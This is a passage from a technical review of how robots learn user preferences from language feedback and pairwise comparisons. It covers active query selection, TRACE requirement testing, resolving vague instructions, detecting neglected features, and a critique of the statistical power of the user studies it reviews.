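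Ellis and colleagues address this by letting the designer define when two rewards count as equivalent. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when the two rewards lead to similar behaviour where the robot will be used. The system then chooses the query that maximises

Σ [average of P(a | Q, w) × P(a | Q, w′) × f(w, w′)] / P(a | Q), over the possible answers a

The average is over pairs of rewards from the current posterior. The expression is the expected similarity of two rewards drawn from the posterior updated with the answer. Ordinary information gain is the special case where f is the logarithm of the updated posterior probability of w. The function f doesn't depend on the query, so the system can calculate it once per round for all pairs of sampled rewards.

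Suppose the kitchen robot will later work at a counter without a pan. Let f be 1 if two users would rank the trajectories there the same way and 0 otherwise. The two users who care only about the pan are then equivalent, since neither has a preference at the counter. With perfect answers and an "about equal" button, a pair that differs only in speed and a pair that differs only in distance each provide 1.5 bits. Under the new score, the speed pair gets 1, because the users consistent with any given answer are all equivalent. The distance pair gets 0.75, because after "about equal" the user might still want the robot to move either faster or slower.

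Ellis and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers on artificial data, on a robot that feeds a patient, and on the quality of online comments. In each case, the system asked its questions in one setting and had to predict preferences in another. In the feeding test, it learned on one model of robot arm and transferred to a different one. The method beat information gain in all three tests. The version designed for a given measure was not always the best on that measure, so choosing f takes some experimentation. The designer also needs example trajectories from the place where the robot will work, and these may not exist yet.

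### A version for the kitchen robot

The pseudocode below combines the corrected score with the stopping rule.

```
candidates = recorded trajectories
answers    = every request the system can recognise, plus "fine"
cost       = price of one question, in bits

repeat:
    draw M sets of weights w from the posterior

    for each candidate trajectory τ:
        for each answer a:
            for each sampled w:
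                p[a, w] = P(a | τ, w)          # response model
            mean[a] = average of p[a, w] over w
        gain[τ] = (1/M) × sum over a and w of
                  p[a, w] × log2(p[a, w] / mean[a])

    if the highest gain is below cost: stop
    show the candidate with the highest gain
    record the answer and update the posterior

train the neural-network reward on all recorded answers
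```

With 100 samples, 32 candidate trajectories and seven possible answers (more or less of three features, and "fine"), each round requires 22,400 probabilities, which a laptop can calculate almost instantly. The response model should include the system's errors in reading feedback as well as the user's errors in giving it. With the 85% accuracy assumed earlier, the 2 bits of information from a middling trajectory fall to 1.15.

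Most alternatives change only one part of this loop. BALD replaces the sampled weights with an ensemble of networks, and the method of Ellis and colleagues replaces the line that calculates the gain. The language-model screening that Mahmud and colleagues use to reject unanswerable questions could go just before the robot shows a trajectory. Plain information gain is a reasonable choice for a first version because it needs no extra training and makes no assumptions about where the robot will work later. If the developer can collect trajectories from the rooms where the robot will be used, the method of Ellis and colleagues is worth the extra work.

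The training loss of Hirota and colleagues has no term for "fine", so the last line needs an addition. The developer could treat "fine" as a preference for the trajectory shown over every imagined change to it. A neural-network reward can fit these preferences, but a linear one can't.

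## Catching misread, ambiguous and incomplete feedback

Choosing a good trajectory to show does not help if the robot misunderstands the reply. A sentence can carry more information than a choice between two trajectories, so a misread sentence can move the robot's reward estimate further in the wrong direction.

### What one misread sentence can do

Suppose the kitchen user wants the robot to stay farther from the pan and says "watch the pan", but the robot reads this as a request to move nearer. The damage depends on the misreading rate in the response model. An overconfident model might put the chance of a correct reading at 99.7%, with 0.1% for each of the three wrong meanings. A realistic model uses the earlier figures of 85% for the correct meaning and 5% for each wrong one. The table also includes a mistaken comparison, in which the user sees two trajectories that differ only in distance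 and accidentally picks the nearer one. The response model for that answer uses an accuracy of 90%.

| User wants | Prior | After a mistaken comparison | After a misread sentence, overconfident model | After a misread sentence, realistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Slower | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Farther from the pan (the truth) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
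| Nearer to the pan | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.997 | 0.85 |

After the mistaken comparison, the robot leans towards "nearer" but still gives more than half of its probability to other users. After the misread sentence, the overconfident robot has almost ruled out the truth. Its remaining entropy is 0.03 bits, which limits the expected gain from any further question, so a robot that stops when the expected gain falls below 0.1 bits would stop here. With the realistic model, another sentence about a middling trajectory has an expected gain of 0.42 bits, so the robot continues.

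If the robot continues, two correct comparisons about distance make "farther" the most probable again under the realistic model, while the overconfident model needs four. A model that gave misreadings zero probability could never recover from one.

Even the realistic model assumes that misreadings are independent, so it doesn't protect against a sentence that the robot misreads every time. If the robot misread "watch the pan" the same way three times, the probability of "nearer" would rise above 99.9%.

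A wrong response model can even make an accurate estimate worse. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studies language models that predict the possible outcomes of a robot's action, such as a push near a hazard. Using the Bradley–Terry formula to train an accurate model on comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes outside the reference distribution. A response model that accounted for how the judge answers limited this shift to at most 1.4 points.

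### Testing a requirement before adopting it

The usual sign of a misreading is a later answer that the robot considered very unlikely. In the example, the overconfident robot assigns a 0.2% probability to hearing "farther" next. If it does hear "farther", it should recheck its earlier reading as well as update its estimate.

TRACE, the algorithm that Li and colleagues introduce, looks for such contradictions deliberately. It assumes that the user has K hidden requirements, all of them on a known list of H candidates. When a user's sentence seems to name a requirement, TRACE treats it as a proposal and does the following:

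1. It adds the candidate provisionally to the requirements it has already adopted.
2. It shows the user an action that meets all of them.
3. If the feedback contradicts any of these requirements, it rejects the candidate. Otherwise it returns to step 2, up to a fixed number of times.
4. If the candidate survives every test, TRACE adopts it permanently.

In the kitchen, the robot would show the user several trajectories that pass near the pan, and the user would presumably object to one of them. The robot should show them as simulated clips, because if it ran them on the real arm, it would make the mistake the test is meant to catch.

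The repetition matters because users don't mention every fault. If each test has a 30% chance of exposing a wrong requirement, the requirement survives five tests 17% of the time and fifteen tests 0.5% of the time. Only a contradiction counts against a candidate requirement. When TRACE tests "comedy", the reply "I did not want a comedy" rules it out, but "I also wanted something from the 1990s" only suggests another requirement to test. The method would fail with a user who only adds requirements and never objects to the wrong ones.

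Li and colleagues analyse two settings. In the falsification setting, the system can tell only whether feedback contradicts the requirements under test, so it picks candidates at random. In the identification setting, it can also extract the name of a requirement that the action violated, and it tests named candidates first. To find all the requirements with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to test this many candidates:

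without named requirements: H × ln(2K/δ)

with reliable named requirements: (64/p_ext) × (K + ln(4/δ))

When feedback names the missing requirements, the amount of feedback needed grows with K/p_ext rather than with the length of the whole list, as it does without names. K is the number of real requirements, and p_ext is the chance that informative feedback yields a missing one.

The factor of 64 makes the second guarantee, for named requirements, weak for short lists. With three requirements, 36 candidates and δ = 5%, the first formula gives 173 tests, while the second gives 473 even if extraction always works. The second guarantee is better only with more than about 100 candidates. In practice, names help with much shorter lists. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with three requirements and a list of 9 candidates, TRACE tested an average of 9 without names and 4 with them.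 With 60 candidates, the averages were 51 and 18.

The second guarantee also assumes that the system never extracts a false requirement, so it does not cover the misreadings that motivate the method. If extraction can fail but the system still recognises contradictions reliably, TRACE remains unlikely to adopt a harmful requirement, but it is not guaranteed to find the right ones quickly.

### How well testing works

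The main experiment, RecMovie, uses 100 simulated users who want films or television shows of a certain type, period, genre or age rating. The system shows lists of three titles and receives feedback built from templates. TRACE with named requirements ended on a list that satisfied the user 73% of the time with a limit of 20 lists per user, and 86% of the time with a limit of 60. The best methods that prompted a language model with the same feedback reached 42% and 48% at those limits. That model, Qwen3-4B, is small, so the gap might be narrower with a stronger one.

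Li and colleagues imitated misreading by replacing some of the extracted requirements with wrong ones of the same kind, such as the wrong decade. They compared TRACE with the best of three methods that adopt every extracted requirement immediately.

| Share of requirements replaced | TRACE | Immediate adoption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

These runs used fifteen tests per candidate and no common limit on lists, which is why TRACE starts at 90%. Immediate adoption did badly even with no replacements, but it matched TRACE on two other tasks with cleaner feedback. Testing is therefore worth doing mainly when readings are unreliable.

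The corruption affected only the proposals, and the rules that detect contradictions still interpreted every message correctly. A home robot could not count on that. When a language model replaced those rules in the version without named requirements, the share of runs in which TRACE showed an acceptable list at any point fell from 57% to 21%. If the same model both proposes and tests, it may also make the same error in both steps. A robot that takes "watch the pan" to mean "come closer" would interpret the user's next "watch the pan!" as approval. Testing the interpretation of a sentence with another kind of answer, such as a pairwise comparison, would be safer.

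The tests also require patience from the user. In one published run, the user wanted sports programmes from the 1980s and named all three requirements in the first message, but TRACE still took 45 more rounds to confirm them. Under the 20-list limit, using one test per candidate instead of five cut the average number of rounds from 18.6 to 4.4, while the success rate fell only from 73% to 65%. With three tests, the success rate was 78%, slightly higher than with five.

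A system can produce a bad result even when it has read the feedback correctly. In a travel-planning task with one language model, TRACE identified all the requirements for 84% of trips, but only 16% of the finished plans passed every check. With another model, the figures were 86% and 90%. A developer who looked only at the plans would have mistaken a fault in the planner for misread feedback.

For a robot, the larger limitation is that TRACE learns only requirements that an action either meets or violates. It could learn "never come within 10 centimetres of the pan", but not how much speed the user would give up for another 10 centimetres of clearance.

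### Working out what a vague sentence meant

"Be careful around that stove" could mean "stay farther away" or "slow down". The user's later feedback may not contradict either reading, so the test for misreadings may miss the problem. A system can detect the ambiguity by asking a language model several times what the sentence means and checking whether the answers would lead to different behaviour. Abi Nader and colleagues let a vague sentence change the weights less, which limits the harm from a wrong reading but doesn't settle what the user meant.

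Masked IRL, Hwang and colleagues' method for training a reward to ignore irrelevant parts of the robot's state, also uses demonstrations to clarify what an instruction means. The user guides the arm by hand and says something like "stay away". The system computes the shortest path between the same two points. It then gives GPT-5 both paths, the instruction and a description of the scene, and prompts it to reword the instruction to explain why the paths differ. If the user's path bends around a laptop, the answer should be "stay away from the laptop". If several objects could explain the bend, the model returns several instructions.

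Hwang and colleagues tested this with six preferences, which were to be near or far from a table, a laptop or a person. They made the instructions vague by removing the object ("stay close") or the relationship ("table"). A random guess would be right one time in three when the object was missing and one time in two when the relationship was. The model's answers included the right instruction 76.4% of the time, and it gave 1.12 answers on average, so it did not succeed simply by listing every possibility.

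Clarifying vague instructions helped the system identify which parts of the state mattered. The share of parts it marked as relevant that were actually relevant rose from 53% to 71%, not far below the 79% for clear instructions. It found slightly fewer of the relevant parts, 88% instead of 91%, because a wrong clarification can direct attention to the wrong object.

On preferences that were not in the training data, the full method ranked pairs of trajectories correctly 21.4% more often than a reward model that used the vague sentences without masks. This gain combines the effects of masking and clarification. It is also somewhat overstated, because Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate run, and a robot in a home could not tell which run that was.

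They also trained on 1,200 demonstrations with a real arm, covering 50 preferences. (MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* gives the number of demonstrations as 50, apparently confusing it with the number of preferences.) Trajectories selected by the learned reward had 44.8% less regret than those of the unmasked model. Two experts gave these demonstrations, so the result does not show how well the method handles the looser movements of ordinary users.

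The method assumes that the user's path differs from the shortest one for the reason they mention. If someone takes a wide path because the robot arm is awkward to hold, the language model will still look for an object to explain the detour, because its prompt tells it to base its answer on visible objects. The tests with vague language covered only distances, so they don't show whether the method would recognise that "be careful" meant "slow down".

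A robot without demonstrations can use a comparison to resolve ambiguous feedback. If "farther" and "slower" are equally likely interpretations, it can show the user a fast trajectory far from the stove and a slow one near it. The user can then choose between them without having to rephrase the request.

### Finding the features nobody taught

TRACE still performed well when half of the feedback messages were deleted at random. It showed an acceptable list at some point in 93% of runs, compared with 95% when it received every message. People's omissions are less random, because someone who never thinks about the pan will never mention it.

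*Robots That Know What to Ask* looks for these omissions in demonstrations. Suppose a person carries a cup across a table ten times, and its distance from a laptop varies widely. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have neglected it while concentrating on the cup. The paper models the probability of a demonstration as

P(τ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × wᵢ × featureᵢ(τ))

where βᵢ measures how much attention the person pays to feature i. If βᵢ is zero, every value of the weight wᵢ explains the demonstrations equally well. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, so the robot has to change what the person attends to.

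The robot detects neglected features by how much they vary across demonstrations. A large variance for one feature may be normal for another, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who attend to different sets of features and record the resulting variances. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best explains the real demonstrations. For example, suppose the observed variance is four times as likely when people ignore the laptop as when they attend to it. If both were equally likely beforehand, the robot assigns an 80% probability to the person having ignored the laptop.

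Many features vary because they are irrelevant, so the system first asks GPT-5.2 which ones a typical person would consider necessary for the task. This keeps the robot from asking about every fork and apple on the table. But the robot also won't ask about a preference that few people share, even though it can't safely guess such a preference.

The robot then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for demonstrations that account for this. When it learns the reward, it uses the new demonstrations for the laptop and the original ones for everything else.

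In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then received up to five more. It generally learned the true reward faster than robots that asked about random features and came close to one that was told which features were missing. Height above the table was a partial exception because trajectories that did well on the other three features often did well on height too, which left little to correct.

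Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot only asked for more demonstrations in the first, showed what it had learned before asking in the second, and named the neglected feature in the third. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the reward of the robot's chosen trajectories, as a fraction of the range of possible rewards.

| Before the new demonstrations | Change in reward |
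|---|---|
| The robot gives no guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot shows its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| The robot names the neglected feature | +0.021 |

The difference was statistically significant but small, and most of it came from how the robot used the demonstrations. When the robot gave all features equal attention while learning, the reward fell by 0.017 even after it had named the feature. When the researchers applied the correct attention weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature therefore helped mainly by identifying what the person was attending to.

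After the robot named a feature, people usually concentrated on it in their demonstrations and became less consistent about the others. When they instead watched the robot's behaviour, they often misidentified the problem. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce their workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred seeing the robot's behaviour, and two preferred no guidance. Everyone was given the same four goals and the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test the detection step on human demonstrations.

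Merker and colleagues later kept this diagnosis but asked for pairwise comparisons instead of more demonstrations.

A robot that learns only from sentences needs another way to notice omissions, such as counting how often each feature has been mentioned. Selection by information gain can help, as long as the robot stays uncertain about features nobody has mentioned. The implicit loss of Yang and colleagues reduces that uncertainty, because it treats not mentioning a feature as a sign that the feature matters less.

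### Checks to run during data collection

- Repeat some comparisons later in the session with the trajectories in the opposite order. Someone who is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gives the same answer twice 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The agreement rate therefore gives a rough accuracy for the response model.
- When testing the system on held-back comparisons, check its confidence as well as its accuracy. If it is right about only 70% of the choices it predicted with 95% confidence, it is overconfident. Twenty comparisons from one user give an error margin of roughly 18 percentage points either way, so it is better to pool the results of several users.
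- Read the inferred preference back to the user in new words, such as "I should stay farther from the pan, even if that makes me slower. Is that right?" Repeating "watch the pan" would only get the user to agree with their own sentence. If the robot's reading is 85% likely to be right and the user answers correctly 95% of the time, a "yes" raises the probability to 99% and a "no" lowers it to 23%. Confirmed requirements can also save time. When Li and colleagues gave TRACE up to two correct requirements at the start, its success with 20 lists rose from 73% to 90%, and the average number of rounds fell from 18.6 to 10.1.
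- Have a person interpret a sample of the sentences and compare the results with the system's readings. The error rate for each meaning can then go into the response model in place of a guess.
- Count how many answers concern each feature. If a feature has none, ask whether it matters before letting the system treat silence as indifference.

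## Testing whether language and active querying help

A robot can interpret every sentence correctly and still learn less than it would from pairwise trajectory comparisons. To test whether language and active querying help, researchers have to teach a robot the same preferences in several ways and compare the results. Yang and colleagues did this for comparative language, and Hirota and colleagues extended the experiments to active querying.

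### Experiments with simulated users

In simulation, the researchers choose the true reward, so they can measure exactly how far the robot is from it. Each simulated user has a linear reward with random weights on the features that the training sentences describe. Yang and colleagues simulated three users in each of the two simulators, and Hirota and colleagues simulated five in Robosuite and three in Meta-World. (Their text reports three random seeds per user, but the captions of their graphs say five.)

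To collect a comparison, the robot shows the simulated user two random trajectories, and the user chooses between them with Bradley–Terry probabilities. To collect language feedback, the robot shows one trajectory, and the user usually asks for the change that would increase the reward most.

Hirota and colleagues compared six methods over 50 queries.

| Method | User sees | How it picks the query | Final reward model |
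|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two trajectories | At random | Neural network |
| Language | One trajectory | At random | Neural network |
| Active language | One trajectory | Information gain, assuming a linear reward | Neural network |
| Purely Bayesian | One trajectory | Information gain, assuming a linear reward | Average of the sampled linear weights |
| BALD | One trajectory | Information gain, using an ensemble | Average of the ensemble |
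| Query by committee | One trajectory | Largest disagreement about the reward | Ensemble |

They judged the methods by two measures, using test trajectories that the encoders had not seen in training. Cross-entropy measures how well the learned reward predicts the user's choices. If the user would prefer trajectory A to trajectory B with probability p, and the learned reward predicts a probability of q, then

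cross-entropy = −p × log₂(q) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − q)

averaged over pairs of trajectories. Lower is better, but the minimum is above zero if the user's own choices are unpredictable. The other measure is the true reward of the trajectory that the learned reward ranks highest, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is closer to what a user cares about, because the user sees only what the robot ends up doing.

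In both simulators, cross-entropy fell faster with language feedback than with comparisons, and faster still when the language queries were chosen actively. The methods ranked in the same order on the true reward of the chosen trajectory. The four active methods had similar curves.

### Better predictions, worse choices

The comparison method's cross-entropy kept improving while the true reward of its chosen trajectory fell. Hirota and colleagues conclude that learning the user's average preferences made the method worse at identifying the best trajectory.

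| Trajectory | True reward | Early estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The early estimate ranks all three correctly but is far too uncertain, with a cross-entropy of 0.95 bits. The later estimate lowers this to 0.71 bits, close to the minimum of 0.70, but leads the robot to pick B instead of A. Cross-entropy averages over every pair, while the robot's choice can depend on a near-tie between the top two trajectories. With only 45 test trajectories in Robosuite and 32 in Meta-World, a few such swaps could lower the curve, so the decline doesn't prove that comparisons fail in general. It does show why a developer should report both measures.

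### Was the simulated contest fair?

Language did better on cross-entropy, even though the comparison method should have had an advantage there because it trains on choices generated by the same formula that the test uses.

In other ways the simulation favoured language. The simulated speaker knows the best available trajectory and points towards it, while the simulated comparer only ranks two random trajectories. Even a random trajectory prompts advice about the most valuable change, but a random pair may be so close in reward that comparing them gives almost no information. The published rule for speakers makes their choice of topic random but includes no mistakes about direction, whereas comparers pick the worse trajectory 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1.

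A real user who has watched three clips doesn't know what the best of several hundred looks like. A fairer simulation would let the simulated user refer only to trajectories they have already seen, and occasionally have them ask for a change in the wrong direction.

Real people also judge clips differently from simulated comparers. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study with five volunteers in which, for some pairs, most preferred the clip with the lower true reward, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. They did so even though the screen showed each clip's score for use as a tiebreaker. Errors like these don't average out as random ones do. A simulation with only random errors can't show whether such errors would do more harm to learning from comparisons or from sentences.

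The simulation also never tested preferences missing from the training sentences, because the same short list of features produced those sentences, the simulated users' rewards and their feedback. If a user dislikes jerky movements but the list has no feature for smoothness, "Move more smoothly" might get a meaningless embedding. The user could still choose the smoother of two trajectories, and a reward network could learn from those choices if its inputs captured smoothness. Comparisons could therefore do better on unfamiliar preferences, which are common in real use.

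The biggest omission is a method that chooses comparisons actively. Five of the six methods use language, four of them with active querying, while the only comparison method chooses pairs at random. The experiment shows that, for these simulated users, language feedback with random querying beats random comparisons, and that active querying improves language feedback further. Without an active comparison method, it can't show whether active language querying beats active comparisons, which is the choice facing a designer who can query actively.

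### Improving a trajectory with people

The studies with people used the real arm and kitchen set. The researchers recorded 32 new trajectories for these studies, and the robot chose both its queries and its best trajectory from those 32.

In the trajectory-improvement study, ten people each started with a poor trajectory and gave feedback one sentence at a time until they were satisfied or had completed ten rounds. They consistently rated the experience and the speed of adaptation positively.

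The distribution of rounds needed had two peaks, with some people satisfied much sooner than others. Hirota and colleagues suggest that the 32 trajectories may not have included what some people wanted, that some people had stricter standards, or that some became more lenient over time. The study tested only one method, so it shows that people liked the process but not that it works better than an alternative.

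### Language against comparisons

The same ten people then taught the robot from scratch, once with 20 sentences and once with 20 comparisons. Five people started with sentences and five with comparisons. The robot chose its queries at random. After every five answers, it showed the trajectory it currently ranked highest, and the person rated that trajectory from 1 to 5.

Language scored 23.9% higher on average in the survey afterwards, which asked about qualities such as trust and how quickly the robot adapted. That percentage depends on how the answers are numbered. On the survey's scale of 1 to 5, a rise from 3.0 to 3.7 is about 23%, but the same rise would be 35% if the answers were numbered 0 to 4. Since no average can exceed 5, the difference was at most 0.96 points.

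People also took 11.3% less time per query with language, even though they had to type. At that rate, they could give about 13% more sentences than comparisons in the same time. Speaking instead of typing might save more time. Hirota and colleagues attribute the slower comparisons to watching two trajectories and to hesitating when the two were nearly equal. Active selection by information gain avoids many near-ties, so it could reduce this difference.

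The survey also asked which qualities people found satisfactory in each method, and they could tick both methods or neither.

| Quality | Language | Comparisons | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1–2% |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 50–69% |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6–18% |

The last column uses a sign test to give the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if neither method had an advantage. The test counts only people who ticked just one method, and the published totals don't show how many ticked both, so some results are ranges. Only the difference in time-efficiency is clearly larger than chance would explain. The result for convenience fits the idea that clicking is easier than writing, but two people out of ten are weak evidence.

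The most direct evidence that language helped the robot learn comes from people's ratings of the trajectories it chose. Hirota and colleagues measured the area under each person's rating curve, which is larger when a method reaches good behaviour early. Language had the larger area (p < 0.05), meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the methods were equally good.

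The ratings for language were lower after the tenth answer than after the fifth. Hirota and colleagues suggest that the earlier average may have been too high by chance, or that people were more lenient when they had watched fewer clips. By the fifth answer, they had seen five trajectories with language and ten with comparisons. The drop could also have come from a swap between two near-equal trajectories at the top of the ranking, as in the example with A and B.

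This study also gave language an advantage, because everyone had just practised giving sentences for up to ten rounds in the trajectory-improvement study and nobody had practised comparisons. Balancing the order of the two formats doesn't correct for that. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier study may have biased participants.

### Active against random querying

Ten people also taught the robot with 20 sentences about randomly chosen trajectories and 20 about actively chosen ones. The two versions looked the same to users, so enthusiasm for a new kind of interface is less likely to explain any difference between them.

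Survey scores were 8.31% higher with active querying, or at most 0.38 points on the five-point scale. The area under the rating curve was also larger, but not significantly (p < 0.33), and the difference in ratings after the twentieth answer wasn't significant either (p < 0.22). A study this small could easily miss a useful improvement, so these results don't show whether active querying helps.

Hirota and colleagues blame the small set of trajectories. With 20 queries and only 32 trajectories, random querying shows many of the same trajectories as active querying. If neither method repeats a trajectory, they share 12.5 trajectories on average. With a pool of 320, they would share an average of 1.25.

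Overlap between the queried trajectories is a plausible but incomplete explanation. After five queries, the two methods would share fewer than one trajectory on average, so active querying could have shown an advantage early. Yet the p-value was smaller at the end of the session than for the whole curve. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because neither p-value is precise enough and active querying may need several answers before its choices improve. The small pool could also hide a benefit because two different reward estimates will often pick the same trajectory from only 32 options.

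### Who took part, and what they heard

In each group of ten, participants rated their own experience with machine learning at 4.1 out of 5 on average. People who know how machine learning works may give the short, comparative sentences about one feature at a time that this method needs. Someone without that background might say "that made me nervous", which doesn't name a feature.

The instructions also made the task easier by telling people to avoid the pan for safety and giving an example sentence for each trained feature: "move faster", "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon". Most participants therefore had similar goals, and many probably copied the style of the examples. The studies had no baseline robot with one fixed reward for everybody, which might have earned good ratings without learning anything about the individual.

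Hirota and colleagues argue that a sentence carries more information than a comparison, and their results are consistent with that. But none of the experiments measured information in bits, and higher ratings could also come from better training data, easier questions or a learning method that uses the same information more efficiently.

### Tests with other users and better comparisons

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) tested language with people who have much more to gain from an easy format. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching kitchen objects. They used three formats to express their preferences about the robot's speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them.

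Open-ended language feedback took 6 minutes and 16 seconds on average. Pairwise comparisons required 153 answers for full coverage, and participants had completed about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. Language feedback also scored better on every part of a standard workload questionnaire.

This shows that a long series of comparisons can be exhausting, but the method asked about every pair, and asking only about the most useful ones might have been less tiring. Shankar and colleagues state that even active comparisons would demand too much of these users, but they didn't test this. They also didn't compare the behaviour learned from the different formats, partly because the comparison data were incomplete. A plain questionnaire took only 4 minutes and 10 seconds, so a new language method should have to beat the questionnaire too.

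*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a robot can learn from a few well-chosen comparisons. The system generates different environments as well as trajectories, and searches for the pair that would reveal the most. Twenty-five people each used it and two other comparison methods, answering six questions per method on each of two tasks: a robot carrying coffee across a table and a robot choosing a delivery route.

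| Method | Correlation with the true reward, table | Correlation with the true reward, route |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments, then selection by information gain | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Trajectories based on the average reward estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 |

These are medians. CRED was significantly better than both alternatives, except against the information-gain method on the table task. People also found its questions easier. Both CRED and the information-gain method (second row) select comparisons by information gain, so the gap between them shows that the quality of the candidates also matters. Even the best selection rule may help little if a robot has only 32 recorded trajectories to choose from.

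Tung and colleagues could calculate these correlations because they assigned people preferences, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. As in the QuickLAP study, this design measures how well people can convey an assigned goal, not how well the robot learns their own preferences. The study also had no language condition, so its results can't be compared directly with those of Hirota and colleagues.

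Mahmud and colleagues come closer to the missing combination, with language and actively selected comparisons in one system, but all their users were simulated.

### Two formats, two selection rules

A better test would have each person teach the robot in four ways, using either comparisons or sentences, with queries chosen either randomly or actively. Both active versions would choose queries by information gain, and all four would train the same kind of reward model. The results would show whether language helps, whether active querying helps, and whether active querying helps one format more than the other.

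Each method should get the same amount of the person's time, say ten minutes, instead of the same number of answers. This should include time spent watching, thinking and responding. Computing time should be reported separately, because a faster computer could reduce it. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, ten experts each spent 21 minutes giving pairwise comparisons and 21 minutes using a tool for comparing groups of trajectories. The group tool led to a better policy in seven of ten sessions, although participants found pairwise comparisons easier to use.

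The other details should close the gaps in the earlier studies:

- The users should be new to the system and have no background in machine learning. They should practise both formats for the same length of time, on a different task, so that the instructions don't suggest what to say.
- The kitchen should contain at least one object that was absent from the training data, such as a glass near the edge of the counter.
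- The robot should choose its queries from several hundred trajectories and its final behaviour from a separate set. The researchers should also move the objects after teaching, to see whether the learned preference carries over.
- The order of the four methods should vary between people, with breaks in between. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, one person who had just finished the comparisons was so tired that their answers distorted the average scores for language.

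At the end, the person would watch the trajectory chosen by each method and rate it without knowing which method chose it. They would also rate a fifth trajectory, chosen by a fixed reward fitted to other people, to test whether personal feedback was worth collecting. These blind ratings should be the main result.

To measure information as well, the researchers could hold back some comparisons and score the system's predictions:

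bits per choice = 1 + log₂(probability given to the person's actual choice)

A prediction made with 50% confidence scores 0, a correct one made with 80% confidence scores 0.68, and a wrong one made with 80% confidence scores −1.32. The average score over many choices measures how much the robot has learned about the person's future answers, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the person's true reward. This measure may favour the methods that learned from comparisons, which is another reason to put the blind ratings first.

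### How many people the test needs

Ten people are too few: according to *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a ten-person study in which each person tries two conditions has only a 24% chance of detecting a typical effect in psychology. A typical effect here is d = 0.4, where d is the average difference between the conditions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. At this size, about two-thirds of people do better in the better condition.

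Small studies are common in this field. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) found 68 experiments with people in the proceedings of two robotics conferences. Only five papers reported a power analysis, which estimates a study's chance of detecting an effect of a given size. But it is feasible to plan a sample size in advance. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) calculated that it needed 27 or 28 participants and recruited 32.

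Hirota and colleagues don't report effect sizes, but their p-values allow a rough estimate. They used a one-sample t-test, which gives the same result as a paired test when researchers apply it to each person's difference between conditions, as *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* explains. *Assessing the Evidential Value of Mental Fatigue and Exercise Research* describes how to recover the test statistic t from a p-value and the number of participants N. The effect size is then d = t/√N. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs about

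N ≈ 7.85/d² + 2

| Question | Source of the estimate | d | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do sentences beat comparisons? | Rating curves in Hirota and colleagues, taking p = 0.05 | 0.72 | 18 |
| Does active querying help with sentences? | Rating curves in Hirota and colleagues, taking p = 0.33 | 0.33 | About 75 |
| Does either one help by a typical amount? | Brysbaert | 0.4 | 52 |
| Does active querying help one format but not the other? | An effect of 0.4 in one format and none in the other | 0.28 | About 100 |

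The estimates in the first two rows are too uncertain to plan a study on. A ten-person study reaches p < 0.05 only if its estimated effect is at least 0.72, so any significant result will look large whatever the true effect is. For active querying, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.95, or from moderate harm to a large benefit. These figures assume two-sided tests. If the test of active querying was one-sided, the estimate falls to 0.14 and the required number of participants rises to about 380. Because estimates from small pilot studies are this unreliable, Brysbaert advises against basing sample sizes on them and recommends starting from the smallest effect that would matter.

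The last row needs the most people because it compares two differences, each with its own noise. The calculation assumes that ratings in the four conditions vary equally and are equally correlated. Bartlett and colleagues calculate that a design with four conditions needs only 23 people, but that sample size is for detecting any difference among the four, not for testing whether one factor changes the effect of the other.

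A hundred people would therefore be a reasonable target. If active querying helps both formats equally, the study could detect an effect as small as 0.2, because each person tries active querying twice, once with each format. Having people rate trajectories in several kitchen layouts would make each person's scores more reliable and further increase the study's power.

The teaching alone would take 67 hours, which is a lot with a single robot arm but manageable with recorded clips. Shankar and colleagues cite evidence that people react to videos of simple robot tasks much as they do to a robot in the room. A smaller group could then repeat the most important comparison with a real arm.
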